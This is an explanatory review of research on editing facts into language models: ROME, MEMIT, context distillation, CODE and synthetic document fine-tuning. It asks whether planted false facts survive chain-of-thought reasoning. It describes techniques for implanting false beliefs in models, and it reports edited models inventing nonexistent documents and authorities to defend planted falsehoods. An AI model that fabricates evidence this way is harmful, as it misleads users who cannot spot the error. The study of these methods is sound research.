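Cricket differs from an obscure fact in popularity as well as plausibility, because its English origins appear in a great many of the texts a model is trained on. Ma and colleagues measured this kind of popularity in three ways, by counting monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, the subject's links to other items in the Wikidata database, and the two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the object. They then grouped CounterFact updates by each measure and edited them into models with ROME and MEMIT.

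When asked a question in its original wording, the models gave the new answer almost as often for popular facts as for others. When the question was paraphrased, they did noticeably worse on popular facts. ROME's success rate for the most popular facts was about 14 points below its average when popularity was measured by page visits, 21 points when measured by links and 9 when measured by paths. For MEMIT, the gaps were about 11, 13 and 7 points.

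The larger gap for links fits the idea that connections to other facts help an old answer persist. If many other facts are connected to England, a reworded question has more ways to lead the model to that answer. But in this analysis, Ma and colleagues tested only whether the new answer appeared after a paraphrase, not whether the model explicitly denied it. A model that failed might have given the old answer, a third one or nonsense.

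Popularity is also only a rough guide to which facts a model can recall. Within most types of relation, the rank correlation between popularity and recall of the old answer was weak, between 0.1 and 0.3. For example, a model may be unable to recall a footballer's mother tongue even if the page about him gets many visits.

Even so, the finding suggests that standard tests may understate how often an edited model contradicts itself about the things people actually ask about. The subjects in editing benchmarks typically get hundreds or a few thousand page visits a month, while those in ordinary question-answering datasets often get tens of thousands. Ma and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B-chat could give the original answer for only 57% of CounterFact's facts, even with examples and instructions to help it. For 43% of the facts in zsRE, another common benchmark, the model assigned the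 old answer no higher probability than the new one before any edit, so it had no preference for the old answer to revert to.

### Remembering a fact and believing it

Evidence so far suggests that facts which clash with a model's earlier knowledge are harder to teach but can last longer once learned. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues added invented facts to a model's training data, then continued training it on other text. The model retained facts that conflicted with common knowledge for tens of thousands of further training steps, but lost mundane facts and scrambled text much sooner.

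This doesn't contradict the results for SDF, because remembering a claim is different from believing it. Most people who have heard that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon can still repeat the claim after learning that it is false, because it is striking enough to remember. A language model might likewise keep producing a strange sentence when given the right prompt while rejecting its content in every other task.

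Slocum and colleagues found something like this separation in models trained without the tag and the ordinary web pages. These models brought up their new fact where it was irrelevant. One model was taught, falsely, that a committee of experts had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. It mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy. The researchers also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, then asked the same question about something true. The models named the implanted fact about equally often in both cases, so its prominence in their responses was not evidence that they believed it.

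A model must still remember the new answer to contradict itself, because it has to state the answer before denying it. Striking false facts may be the most likely to cause this, since they are memorable enough for the model to state first and implausible enough for it to then correct. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. An experiment could teach a model facts of varying strangeness, continue training it on unrelated text, and measure how long it keeps stating each new answer and how often it denies it. If both increase for the strangest facts, lasting memory would be making contradictions more likely.

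A new fact can be hard for a model to learn even when it doesn't replace an old answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, only some of which it already knew. The model learned the new ones more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions about things it had known before. Slow learning alone is therefore not evidence of a conflict between two answers.

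When a model fails to absorb a fact about something it knew nothing about, it has no earlier belief to return to, so it is more likely to guess or to say that it doesn't know. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, for example, the model initially declined to answer about half of the open questions about after-cutoff facts because the events were too recent. After SDF, it still declined about a fifth. The published belief rates for these facts cover only the questions that the model answered.

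## What changes when the model reasons before answering

When a model answers "Australia" immediately, it hasn't written anything that could lead it back to England. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought can run to hundreds of words. Such a model may go over the history of cricket before it names a country. Gao and colleagues measured how this affects new facts by asking edited models the same questions with and without reasoning.

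Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model and writes much shorter chains of thought when told to work step by step. They tested two sets of updates. The realistic set had 38 changes of political leaders, chief executives and company headquarters, with invented people taking over real offices, such as Marek Lepp as president of Estonia. The other set had 341 counterfactual updates from MQuAKE. They removed the most implausible of these, such as one that located Germany in Africa, but kept one that made Swedish the official language of Japan. They also dropped every multi-hop question that either model got wrong before editing, so later failures are unlikely to come from gaps in what the models knew.

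Their own training method is context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a text as it would answer with that text in its prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads a short news story about the change and answers multi-hop questions that depend on it. Another copy, the student, gets the same questions, in 90% of cases without the story. If c is the story, q the question and r the response, training reduces

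D( p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q) )

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student gives every response the same probability as the teacher does. In the answer-only version, r is just the final answer, and the reasoning section before it is empty. In the reasoning-trace version, r also includes the teacher's written reasoning. Answer-only training therefore puts no direct pressure on what the student writes while it reasons, just as training on "Australia" puts none on the next sentence.

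### Edits that disappear during reasoning

After editing with ROME, Qwen3 gave the new answer to 90.3% of direct questions about the realistic updates when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, that rate dropped to 5.3%, or 2 of the 38 facts. The rate fell from 91.2% to 9.6% with MEMIT and from 96.5% to 17.5% with AlphaEdit. These questions asked only for the new fact, such as who South Korea's head of state is, so the model didn't have to combine it with anything else. Llama's rate fell less, from 91.2% to 28.9% with ROME.

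*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that edited reasoning models often produce the right next token but return to outdated knowledge as they reason. Damage to the model could have caused some of this, because the paper also found that 100 edits in a row brought accuracy on reasoning benchmarks close to zero for most editing methods.

The ROME model that Gao and colleagues tested performed much better. It correctly answered 88.6% of questions about neighbouring facts, such as a country's currency, with reasoning and 76.3% without. Reasoning apparently helped it recover old facts that the edit had disturbed by accident. It may also have helped the model recover the old facts that the edit was meant to replace, but Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers matched those old facts.

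The ROME edits also carried over poorly to paraphrased questions. Even without reasoning, the model gave the new answer to only 37.7% of them, far below the 90.3% figure. A chain of thought usually starts by restating the question, so it may act as another paraphrase.

One AlphaEdit transcript shows silent reversion during reasoning. The model was asked for the head of state of the country that Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, belongs to. It identified Estonia, went through some dates and answered Alar Karis, the real president. The published parts of its reasoning never mention Marek Lepp, the president in the new fact, so they give no sign that the model considered that fact and rejected it.

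Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers looks much safer, with 96.5% of the realistic facts surviving when the researchers asked for reasoning, but these models had mostly stopped reasoning. One, asked about the leader of a Japanese composer's country, left its reasoning section empty and named the planted prime minister. When the fine-tuned models did reason, they could lose the fact. One wrote that Lepp had been Estonia's president from 2016 to 2021 and that a "Kadri Sikk" had then replaced him. Estonia has never had a president of that name, and Lepp's dates belong to the real president Kersti Kaljulaid. Another model, which had learned that Shakespeare wrote *Doctor Faustus*, began its reasoning with Shakespeare, continued "But wait, I think Christopher Marlowe wrote Doctor Faustus", and settled on Marlowe. This is the same reversal as in the cricket example, but it happens before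 the final answer.

### Plausible and implausible facts

The models trained by context distillation gave a more mixed result. These are Qwen3's scores on multi-hop questions:

| Training and test | Realistic, one new fact | Realistic, several new facts | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training, no reasoning | 93.8% | 71.9% | 89.0% |
| Answer-only training, with reasoning | 94.4% | 99.0% | 43.6% |
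| Reasoning-trace training, with reasoning | 89.8% | 58.3% | 83.0% |

Reasoning helped most with realistic questions that need several new facts. One asks who runs the local government of the city where Android's developer has its headquarters. The model needs two new facts to answer it, that Google has moved to New York and that Cassandra Vane heads the city's government. A model that reasons can write down "New York" and continue from there, whereas a model that answers at once has to take both steps before its first word. With reasoning, the number of correct answers rose from 23 to nearly all 32, which is too large a rise to be noise even on such a small test.

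On the counterfactual questions, reasoning halved the score. Part of this is a compounding of smaller losses, because these questions can depend on up to four edited facts. When the researchers asked for the edited facts directly, the score fell from 98.6% to 72.3%. If each fact survives reasoning with probability 0.72, independently of the others, the chance that all the facts in a question survive is

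two facts: 0.72² ≈ 0.52

three facts: 0.72³ ≈ 0.37

The observed 43.6% lies between these values. The model also gets real questions wrong for other reasons, but losing about a quarter of the individual facts could cause much of the drop.

One of these facts is Harry Kendall Thaw's marriage to Vishal Bhardwaj, which the model recalled and then dismissed. The test question asked for the citizenship of Thaw's partner, and the expected answer was Jamaica because another update had made Bhardwaj a Jamaican citizen. The model reached Jamaica, then wrote "Wait, but it should be fictional, right?" It switched to Thaw's real wife and answered the United States, based on her birthplace. The doubt was well founded, since Thaw died in 1947 and Bhardwaj was born in 1965. Gao and colleagues had removed marriages between people who lived centuries apart, but the gap here was shorter, so this couple was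 not removed.

The model responded similarly to the planted fact that Japan's official language is Swedish. Asked for the official language of the home country of the author of the comic *Naruto*, it first named Akira Toriyama, who created *Dragon Ball*, then corrected this to Masashi Kishimoto. It worked out that the answer should be Swedish, but discarded that with the same kind of check, adding that "in reality" the language is Japanese, and answered Japanese.

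Gao and colleagues conclude that writing out the reasoning exposes the conflict between an implausible update and earlier knowledge. The results for reasoning-trace training suggest that the loss matters too. When training included the teacher's reasoning, which used the new fact to reach the answer, the student's score on counterfactual questions answered with reasoning rose from 43.6% to 83.0%, even though the facts were just as implausible.

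This training made the student worse on realistic questions, where it sometimes repeated irrelevant parts of the teacher's reasoning. In one case, it correctly recalled that the band The Fireballs came from the United States, but then switched to the Dominican Republic, whose new president was the subject of another update, and answered with his name.

Implausibility also had a much smaller effect on ReCoE, a benchmark of counterfactual updates that asks models to compare, count or sort things. With answer-only training, Qwen3's average score fell only from 78.9% without reasoning to 73.6% with it. Reasoning may help with counting and sorting enough to hide some lost facts, but strange updates don't always lead to a drop as large as the 45 points on MQuAKE.

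### Longer reasoning that changed little

Slocum and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B and found almost no loss. They used SDF to teach it six false facts, of which two were egregious, two subtle, and two about events before the model's knowledge cutoff. They then asked open questions about each fact and lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- They told the model to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps.
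- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They asked it to think aloud for periods ranging from five seconds to a full working day.
- They fixed the number of reasoning tokens, cutting off longer chains of thought and preventing shorter ones from ending.

The instructions also told the model to question the reliability of its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently weakened the false beliefs, including those about the egregious facts. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself.

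In one transcript, about the new claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, the model had instructions to look for conflicts. It recalled that 350°F is common advice and considered both temperatures, but still chose 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues also found that the model switched between the true claim and the planted false one partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. With egregious facts, it usually switched to the true claim, as in the Thaw example. With more plausible facts, it usually switched to the false one. Because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, a flat average doesn't show that every response was stable.

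The low rate of switching has at least two possible explanations. The model may have had nothing left to object to after its training. Or it may have lacked the habit of questioning its own beliefs, which Slocum and colleagues suggest current reasoning training gives models little incentive to develop. If so, the result would be less reassuring for anyone who relies on SDF, because later models might learn the habit.

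### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments used the same base model, so its size and original training can't explain the difference. The length of the reasoning can't easily explain it either, because responses from Gao and colleagues' models averaged 287 tokens in one comparison, well below the longest reasoning that Slocum and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues' prompts also asked only for step-by-step reasoning and didn't tell the model to doubt anything.

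SDF and answer-only training used very different material. SDF used 40,000 documents for each fact, and nearly every token counted towards the loss. Answer-only training used about 60 examples for each counterfactual fact, repeated ten times, and the only target was a short answer. SDF documents also contain the kind of text that a model writes while reasoning, such as explanations, evidence and consequences. When the cake model reasoned about oven temperatures, it could draw on thousands of passages in favour of 450°F. The Thaw model had learned to use the marriage in short answers but had little training in writing about it. The gain from reasoning-trace training fits this account, because that training changed what the student learned to write before the answer but kept the facts and questions the same.

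Plausibility probably mattered as well. The two experiments had largely similar results for believable facts, since models given answer-only training still stated the realistic updates after reasoning. The results differ for strange facts, but some of those were stranger than others. A wrong oven temperature contradicts many recipes, while the Thaw marriage is impossible.

The questions and scoring also made losses more visible in Gao and colleagues' experiment than in Slocum and colleagues'. A model can get a multi-hop question wrong by reverting on any of its facts, whereas Slocum and colleagues asked about one fact at a time. The fairest comparison with their result is therefore the drop on direct questions, from 98.6% to 72.3%, which is still substantial. Slocum and colleagues' scoring could also exclude an answer that hedged between 350°F and 450°F as ambiguous, while Gao and colleagues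 would count any answer other than the expected one as wrong.

I expect the training material to account for most of the gap, but neither experiment separates its effect from that of plausibility. One way to separate them would be to train the model on 40,000 documents about the Thaw marriage and then ask for his partner's citizenship. If the model still called the marriage fictional, heavy training would not be enough to stop it from rejecting an impossible fact when it reasons.

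### Reasoning about a picture

A conflict is easier to identify when the model's input contains evidence against the new fact. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text. In one example, the picture shows the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and the new fact is that the institution is Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the library, acknowledged the claim about Brasenose, and rejected it.

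This pattern was clearest with IKE, the method that puts the new fact in the prompt. The model would describe the picture, state that the new fact contradicted it, and answer according to the picture. Huang and colleagues tested the model with a different photograph of the subject from the one used in the edit. They counted a response as a success only if it gave the new answer and a judge confirmed that the reasoning relied on the new fact. Vision-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded in 57.2% of cases when the picture was compatible with the new fact and 10.8% when the picture clearly contradicted it.

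LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, still succeeded in 92.3% of the contradictory cases. Huang and colleagues take this to confirm that the failure is specific to models that can reason against a new fact. Their own results make this doubtful, because Qwen2.5-VL, which has no built-in reasoning either, succeeded in only 6.1% of the contradictory cases, fewer than Vision-R1. The three models differ in many other ways, and a model that recognises pictures well may rely on them more.

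After fine-tuning, Vision-R1 produced its usual reasoning format in none of the tested responses, yet its success rate still fell from 68.7% on compatible pictures to 22.4% on contradictory ones. A picture can evidently override a new fact even without properly formed reasoning.

Huang and colleagues reversed this outcome with further training. They rewarded Qwen2.5-VL for acknowledging what the picture showed, writing a word such as "however" or "despite", and then committing to the new fact. Together with earlier training on worked examples, this produced a success rate of 96.9% on contradictory pictures. The model still pointed out the contradiction but now resolved it in favour of the text, so noticing a conflict doesn't determine which answer a model will keep.

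### Old associations or a noticed contradiction

Reasoning could bring back an old answer by giving old associations more chances to surface. Research on ordinary recall supports this. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps even with questions that need no intermediate steps, because the extra tokens allow more computation and writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–15% of those they hadn't stored. After a shallow edit, "Alar Karis" may likewise still be stored, but out of reach of a direct question until the model starts writing about Estonian presidents.

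Reasoning could also let the model detect a real inconsistency. If so, the model should abandon the claim about Thaw's marriage more often than a claim about a change of president, and its answers should show some doubt when it does. Both results appeared with answer-only training. The AlphaEdit model's answer about Estonia fits this explanation badly, because a new president is plausible and the answer showed no doubt about him.

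The length of the reasoning also helps distinguish the explanations. If each extra sentence could bring back an old association, longer reasoning should cause more reversion. Gao and colleagues attribute Llama's smaller losses to its shorter reasoning, and its score on the counterfactual multi-hop questions fell only from 84.8% to 78.3%. But Llama is also a larger model with different training, which could also explain the difference. In their other comparisons, they found no clear relationship between reasoning length and accuracy, except in models that had largely stopped reasoning. Slocum and colleagues deliberately varied the length in a single model and found no effect, so longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to cause reversion when the model has learned a fact from many documents.

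The two explanations probably apply to different edits. Old associations better explain the collapse of ROME and AlphaEdit, while a noticed contradiction better explains reversion on the strange facts taught by answer-only training. Even there, the written doubt might not cause the reversion, since the model could produce "It should be fictional" when the old answer has already become more probable. Removing that sentence and letting the model continue would test this. Gao and colleagues publish two traces containing such a doubt, but don't report how many of the failures did.

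In both traces, the model also referred to information that wasn't in the prompt. It wrote that Bhardwaj's citizenship was "provided in the information" and that "previous context" had mentioned Swedish. During training, the model had seen the news story in about one example in ten, and it may have learned to treat the new fact as something a user had told it. Treating a fact this way doesn't by itself make a model reject it. In the Estonian example, the model trained by context distillation recalled "the news on October 12, 2026" and correctly answered Marek Lepp.

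## How the teaching material affects denial

Gao and colleagues taught the model new facts through short news stories, which is why it could recall a news report about Marek Lepp. In the story for another update, an invented *Sports Illustrated* report describes Japanese baseball rulebooks dating from 1630 and Dutch traders who later took the game to the United States. The researchers also ran a version with only the bare statement that baseball was created in Japan, so comparing the two can show what the story adds.

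These are Qwen3-32B's scores on the counterfactual updates when it reasons before answering:

| What the training covered | Single statements: direct questions | Single statements: multi-hop questions | Stories: direct questions | Stories: multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 14.1% | 16.3% | 72.3% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning and answer | 2.2% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 83.0% |

Training on the teacher's reasoning nearly doubled the multi-hop score when the teaching material was stories, but cut it to a quarter when the material was single statements. Whether training on reasoning helps evidently depends on what the reasoning contains.

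### What a sceptical teacher passes on

When the teacher's prompt contained a bare statement instead of a story, the teacher's output often questioned the statement. One prompt stated that Cassandra Vane heads New York's government. The teacher called this "probably a fictional scenario" because the mayor was Eric Adams, then wrote that the user's fact took precedence, but it answered with Vane's birthplace, which the question hadn't asked for. Another prompt stated that Martin Luther King was a citizen of Vietnam. The teacher noted the conflict, accepted the statement anyway and correctly named Hanoi as the capital of his country.

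A student trained on such reasoning learns to agree with what the user has just said, even when it contradicts the student's prior knowledge. At test time the user hasn't said anything about the fact, so the student answers from that prior knowledge. Both models that answered "Eric Adams" to the question about Grove Press had learned from single statements.

The teacher also relied on its prompt when the prompt contained a story. When asked about Mozilla's headquarters, it cited "the recent news from TechCrunch" and wrote that its earlier knowledge might have been different. But it described the move as something that had happened, and the student learned to recall the news as a past event.

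Students that learned from statements and sceptical reasoning seem to have changed very little. They answered 97.2% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly, up slightly from 96.5% before training, while students that learned from stories dropped to 87.1%.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the collapse. In the published training examples with stories, the story comes with a sentence describing the news as superseding the model's earlier knowledge, and both are removed from the student's prompt. In the examples with single statements, only the statement is removed, so the student's prompt still contains a sentence describing the fact "given above" as the most recent knowledge, with no fact above it. A student might have learned the fact but tied it to this sentence, which the test questions leave out. Adding the sentence to the test questions would show how much this matters.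 The wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because the prompts for answer-only training had similar wording, and students trained that way still gave the new answer to 98.0% of direct questions when they answered immediately.

Gao and colleagues describe stories as beneficial in every setting, but the benefit was smaller when the model didn't reason. On multi-hop questions about the realistic updates, models trained to give only an answer scored 95.2% with statements and 93.8% with stories. On the counterfactual updates, stories raised the score from 77.0% to 89.0%. The differences are larger when the model writes something before it answers, which also gives it a chance to reason its way to denying the new fact.

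Background on the people involved did not make up for the lack of a news report. For the realistic updates, the teacher always got the same biography of the new officeholder, along with either a news report of the appointment or a one-line statement. After training on the teacher's reasoning, the student recalled every new fact taught with a report but only 10.5% of those taught with a statement.

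The type of practice question also affected how well the model could use new facts. Gao and colleagues trained another student on the same stories, but gave it only reworded direct questions for practice, such as who leads the British government. On the counterfactual updates, this student recalled 99.4% of the new facts, slightly more than the student that practised on multi-hop questions. But it answered only 60.8% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 83.0% for the other student.

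### Training on what the student would write

Li and colleagues designed CODE to prevent self-refutations, but none of these scores measures how often they occur. A causal narrative in the prompt had almost stopped the denials, so CODE trains the model to behave as if the narrative were still in the prompt.

The teacher π_T is the unedited model π₀ with the narrative N added to the question q:

π_T(· | q) = π₀(· | q, N)

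The student, π_θ, sees only the question. In the first stage, the teacher writes several pieces of reasoning about the new answer, and CODE gives each one, z, a score:

r(z) = (1/|o′|) Σⱼ log π₀(o′ⱼ | q, z, o′₁ … o′ⱼ₋₁)

Here o′ is the new answer and |o′| is its length in tokens. The score is the average log-probability that the unedited model assigns to the tokens of o′ when given the reasoning but not the narrative. Reasoning should score higher if it makes sense to a reader who hasn't seen the article. It may also score higher if it mentions Australia early, since models tend to repeat recent text. CODE keeps the highest-scoring piece of reasoning and fine-tunes the student to write it, followed by the answer.

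In the second stage, the student writes its own responses. At every token, CODE compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those the teacher would give at the same point in the same text:

L = E_y [ Σₜ D( π_T(· | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The student generates the response y, and D is the same divergence that Gao and colleagues used. Training a model on its own output in this way is called on-policy distillation.

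An invented example shows why this should reduce denial. Suppose the student has written "Cricket was created in Australia." and would now start a retraction with probability 0.30. The teacher, with the article in its prompt, would do so with probability 0.01. If retracting and not retracting are the only two options, the loss at this point is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.30) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.70) ≈ 0.31

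and it falls to zero only when the student's probability of retracting also reaches 0.01. The simple loss discussed earlier, −log p(Australia | question), has no such term. If the student does write "However", the loss also covers what the teacher would write next, so the student gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A student that trains only on the teacher's responses rarely sees those mistakes.

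The student writes nine responses per training example, each at most 180 tokens long. To save memory, CODE compares only the 24 most probable tokens from each model. Training doesn't directly correct retractions that come after the first 180 tokens, though the habit of supporting the answer may carry over to later text.

### CODE's results

CODE's self-refutation rates on false facts were 6.5% to 11.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4.4% to 5.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B, well below the 20% to 45% typical of the other methods. On real changes, the rate was 0.5% for both models.

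The comparison reflects differences in teaching material as well as algorithms. CODE had an article about every update, while methods such as MEMIT had only the subject, relation and new answer. Li and colleagues don't report results for simply fine-tuning the model on the same articles, which would be the natural baseline.

CODE also improved multi-hop reasoning. With it, LLaMA correctly answered 59% to 67% of the questions about false facts, and Qwen 71% to 76%. The scoring is generous, because Li and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if the model got any one right. A model with an independent 50% chance on each wording would score 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

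Models that contradicted themselves less didn't always reason better. CaKE trains on extra multi-hop examples, so Li and colleagues also gave CODE comparable data. Qwen then answered 80.5% to 87.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly with CaKE, compared with 74.5% to 83.5% with CODE. Yet the CaKE models refuted themselves on 28.6% to 45.1% of updates, while the CODE models did so on 1.8% to 3.6%. On three-step questions about real changes, LLaMA scored 79.5% when trained with AdaLoRA and 70.5% with CODE. A model can apparently use a new fact in a chain of reasoning and still deny it when asked to describe the subject.

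The training takes fairly little compute. A single update to Qwen took 569 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and a batch of 90 took about 55 seconds per update. These times don't include writing the articles. With 90 real changes in one batch, CODE still had higher multi-hop accuracy than the other methods.

### Separating the story from the method

Li and colleagues removed parts of CODE to see what each one contributed. These are the results for false facts from two-step questions:

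| Version of CODE | LLaMA: multi-hop accuracy | LLaMA: self-refutation | Qwen: multi-hop accuracy | Qwen: self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.0% | 6.5% | 75.3% | 5.8% |
| No causal narrative | 14.8% | 22.7% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| First stage only | 5.0% | 21.3% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Second stage only | 12.0% | 0.9% | 31.0% | 45.4% |

On Qwen, the training method alone produced most of the gain in reasoning. Without narratives, the model answered 62.0% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 1.5% before editing and 34.0% with the best locate-then-edit method. But it refuted itself on 54.4% of the updates, more often than after MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Adding the narratives cut that rate to about a tenth and raised multi-hop accuracy by 13 points. So for this model, the narratives were mainly responsible for reducing denial, though the comparison can't separate the effect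 of their causal explanations from that of the rest of their text.

LLaMA, by contrast, benefited from the training only when the material included narratives. Without them, it did about as well on reasoning and self-refutation as it did after an EMMET edit.

Qwen may have denied so much without the narratives because the teacher's responses were sceptical. A teacher given only a bare statement might produce doubts like those Gao and colleagues found in their teacher's reasoning. The second stage would then train the student to reproduce those doubts token by token. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues don't publish the teacher's responses from this version, and their Qwen model is smaller and older than the one with the documented doubts.

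The version with only the first stage is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute its poor results to exposure bias, in which a model trained only on someone else's text does badly when it has to continue its own. But LLaMA stated only 20.7% of the required facts correctly after this stage, compared with 20.3% before any training, so it had learned almost nothing that exposure bias could disrupt. Longer fine-tuning on the same reasoning might have done much better.

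The second stage alone fails because a student that has never learned to answer "Australia" mostly writes responses about England, and the teacher's predictions for how to continue them are a poor guide to defending the answer "Australia". The first stage brings the student close enough to the teacher for comparing their predictions to be useful.

### Variety, clarity and realism

CODE uses one article per fact, while synthetic document fine-tuning uses tens of thousands of documents. Slocum and colleagues varied these documents to find which features matter.

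To measure the effect of variety, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts produced them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description of the false world. These paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model directly about the fact, but much worse when the model had to use the fact elsewhere, such as in estimates or practical tasks.

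This resembles the result for practice questions, where rewording a direct question taught the model to recall the fact but not to use it. It may also help explain self-refutation. Training only on paraphrases gives a model many ways to state that cakes bake at 450°F but little text about what follows from that, and a long response soon has to go beyond the statement. Slocum and colleagues didn't count retractions, though, so nobody has shown that variety reduces them.

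Another experiment started with deliberately poor documents that were vague, contradicted the description in places, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the documents with a different aim each time. Making them consistent with the description or having them state the fact more clearly strengthened the model's belief considerably, while making them look more realistic had little effect.

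The apparent authority of the sources mattered even less. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model's belief in the facts was about equally strong in each case. A careful reader would trust a famous institute more than an unnamed writer, but the source made little difference to these models, at least when every document agreed. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic.

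The form of the training text had some effect on how strongly the model believed the new fact. Documents worked better than plain explanatory passages with the same total number of tokens. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, but only when the model was trained on both the user's and the assistant's words. The usual practice of training only on the assistant's words weakened belief, perhaps because it left the model less text about the fact to learn from.

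These results suggest that causal narratives may work because they state the new fact clearly and consistently. CODE's articles have to state the new answer unambiguously and reject the old one, and clear, consistent statements helped most in the document experiments. But all of those documents came from descriptions that included supporting evidence and consequences, so the experiments can't show that a model would do as well without any explanation.

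### Consistency with invented evidence

After CODE training, the Qwen model no longer retracted its answer about cricket. When asked where the game came from, it answered Australia and cited "colonial-era documents from the 1790s". It said these described a fully developed game there before anyone had codified or documented cricket in England. The documents don't exist, and the model probably learned about them from its training article, as it did with the archival discovery that supposedly proved ABBA had recorded *The Unforgettable Fire*.

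The story doesn't fit the history of cricket either. English players wrote down the first known laws of the game in 1744, and Britain founded its first Australian colony in 1788, so papers from the 1790s couldn't predate the English rules. If a model can still give these dates, they contradict its new answer, but the self-refutation rate counts only denials that appear in the response. Asking when the laws of cricket were first written, and then where the game began, would be a harder test.

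The same model gave a different account when the question listed both countries as options. It wrote that the sport had been evolving for centuries and that English settlers had formalised the modern version in Australia. This describes where people wrote the rules, so it is easier to reconcile with an English origin than the claim the model was trained on. The model then concluded that cricket was "actually created in Australia". The judge would accept this response because the model never denied its answer, but the account supports that answer only if creating a game means codifying it.

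To check whether their models had learned the explanation, Li and colleagues added "Why?" to the questions. Among successful updates, the models gave the intended reason for 66.0% to 86.5% of the false facts and for more than 91% of the real changes. They conclude that CODE builds the causal logic into the model's weights. But a model that had only memorised the article's main points would also pass this test. Distinguishing memorisation from learned causal logic would require questions about consequences that the article doesn't mention.

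Models may also invent support that is not in their training material. When the models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used a new false fact in a programming task or in advice, they made up authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated. The paper compares this to the behaviour of models trained with SDF.

Some of the invented details come from the people and programs that write the training text. One synthetic conversation published by Slocum and colleagues recommends a real textbook, Wayne Gisslen's *Professional Baking*, as a source for baking cakes at 450°F. Their results suggest that using real names is unnecessary, since documents without recognisable names worked just as well. Leaving out real people and books would at least stop the model from learning false claims about them along with the intended one.

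A confident answer with invented evidence can be worse for a user than a contradiction, because a reader who sees "Australia. However, it was actually England" can at least tell that something is wrong. The problem is smaller with a true update because, as Li and colleagues point out, real news reports can replace the invented article. CODE's answer about the Scottish government correctly included that Nicola Sturgeon had resigned and that Humza Yousaf had won the election to succeed her.

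The second stage of CODE lowers the probability of the same kind of text that the self-refutation rate counts, so a low rate is partly a sign that the training worked as designed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* acknowledges a similar problem with its own method, which rewarded models for using a false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The paper warns that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. Tests that CODE didn't train for would give better evidence that the old answer no longer influences the model. Two examples are raising objections over several turns and asking the model to find errors in a text about Australian cricket, but Li and colleagues report neither.

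### Damage that standard tests miss

CODE passed the usual checks for side effects. After 90 real changes, Qwen scored 71.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.0% before. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 83.6% to 87.3%. CaKE reduced the MMLU score to 39.4%. The MMLU scores of the models that Gao and colleagues trained stayed within a point of their original values.

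Such benchmarks can miss other kinds of damage. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which cites Nutter and colleagues (2026) and Højmark and Scheurer (2026), SDF can degrade a model in ways that have nothing to do with the planted fact. The paper used a test from Nutter and colleagues that asks whether a named thing is real or fictional and records p(e), the probability that the model calls the thing e real. The score is

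average p(e) over 24 real things − average p(e) over 24 fictional things

so a model that tells them apart perfectly scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart at all scores 0. Some of the fictional names were famous, such as Hogwarts. Others were new inventions, such as a mineral called orrenite.

Qwen3-8B models that had learned a single false fact through SDF lost much of this ability, though their scores on MMLU and two other benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's. They may have lost it because training on thousands of documents that present invented things as real teaches a model that an unfamiliar name probably refers to something real. This would make the model less likely to deny the false fact it was trained on, but also more likely to accept other made-up things.

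The damage may be avoidable. In the same experiment, a single model trained on thousands of false facts, each introduced in the prompt, kept most of its ability to tell real from fictional. Its training also included documents about true facts and ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, while the description of the single-fact models mentions neither. This extra data could have protected the model, and the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed into their training might do the same. Neither they nor Li and colleagues tested whether their own models could still tell real from fictional.

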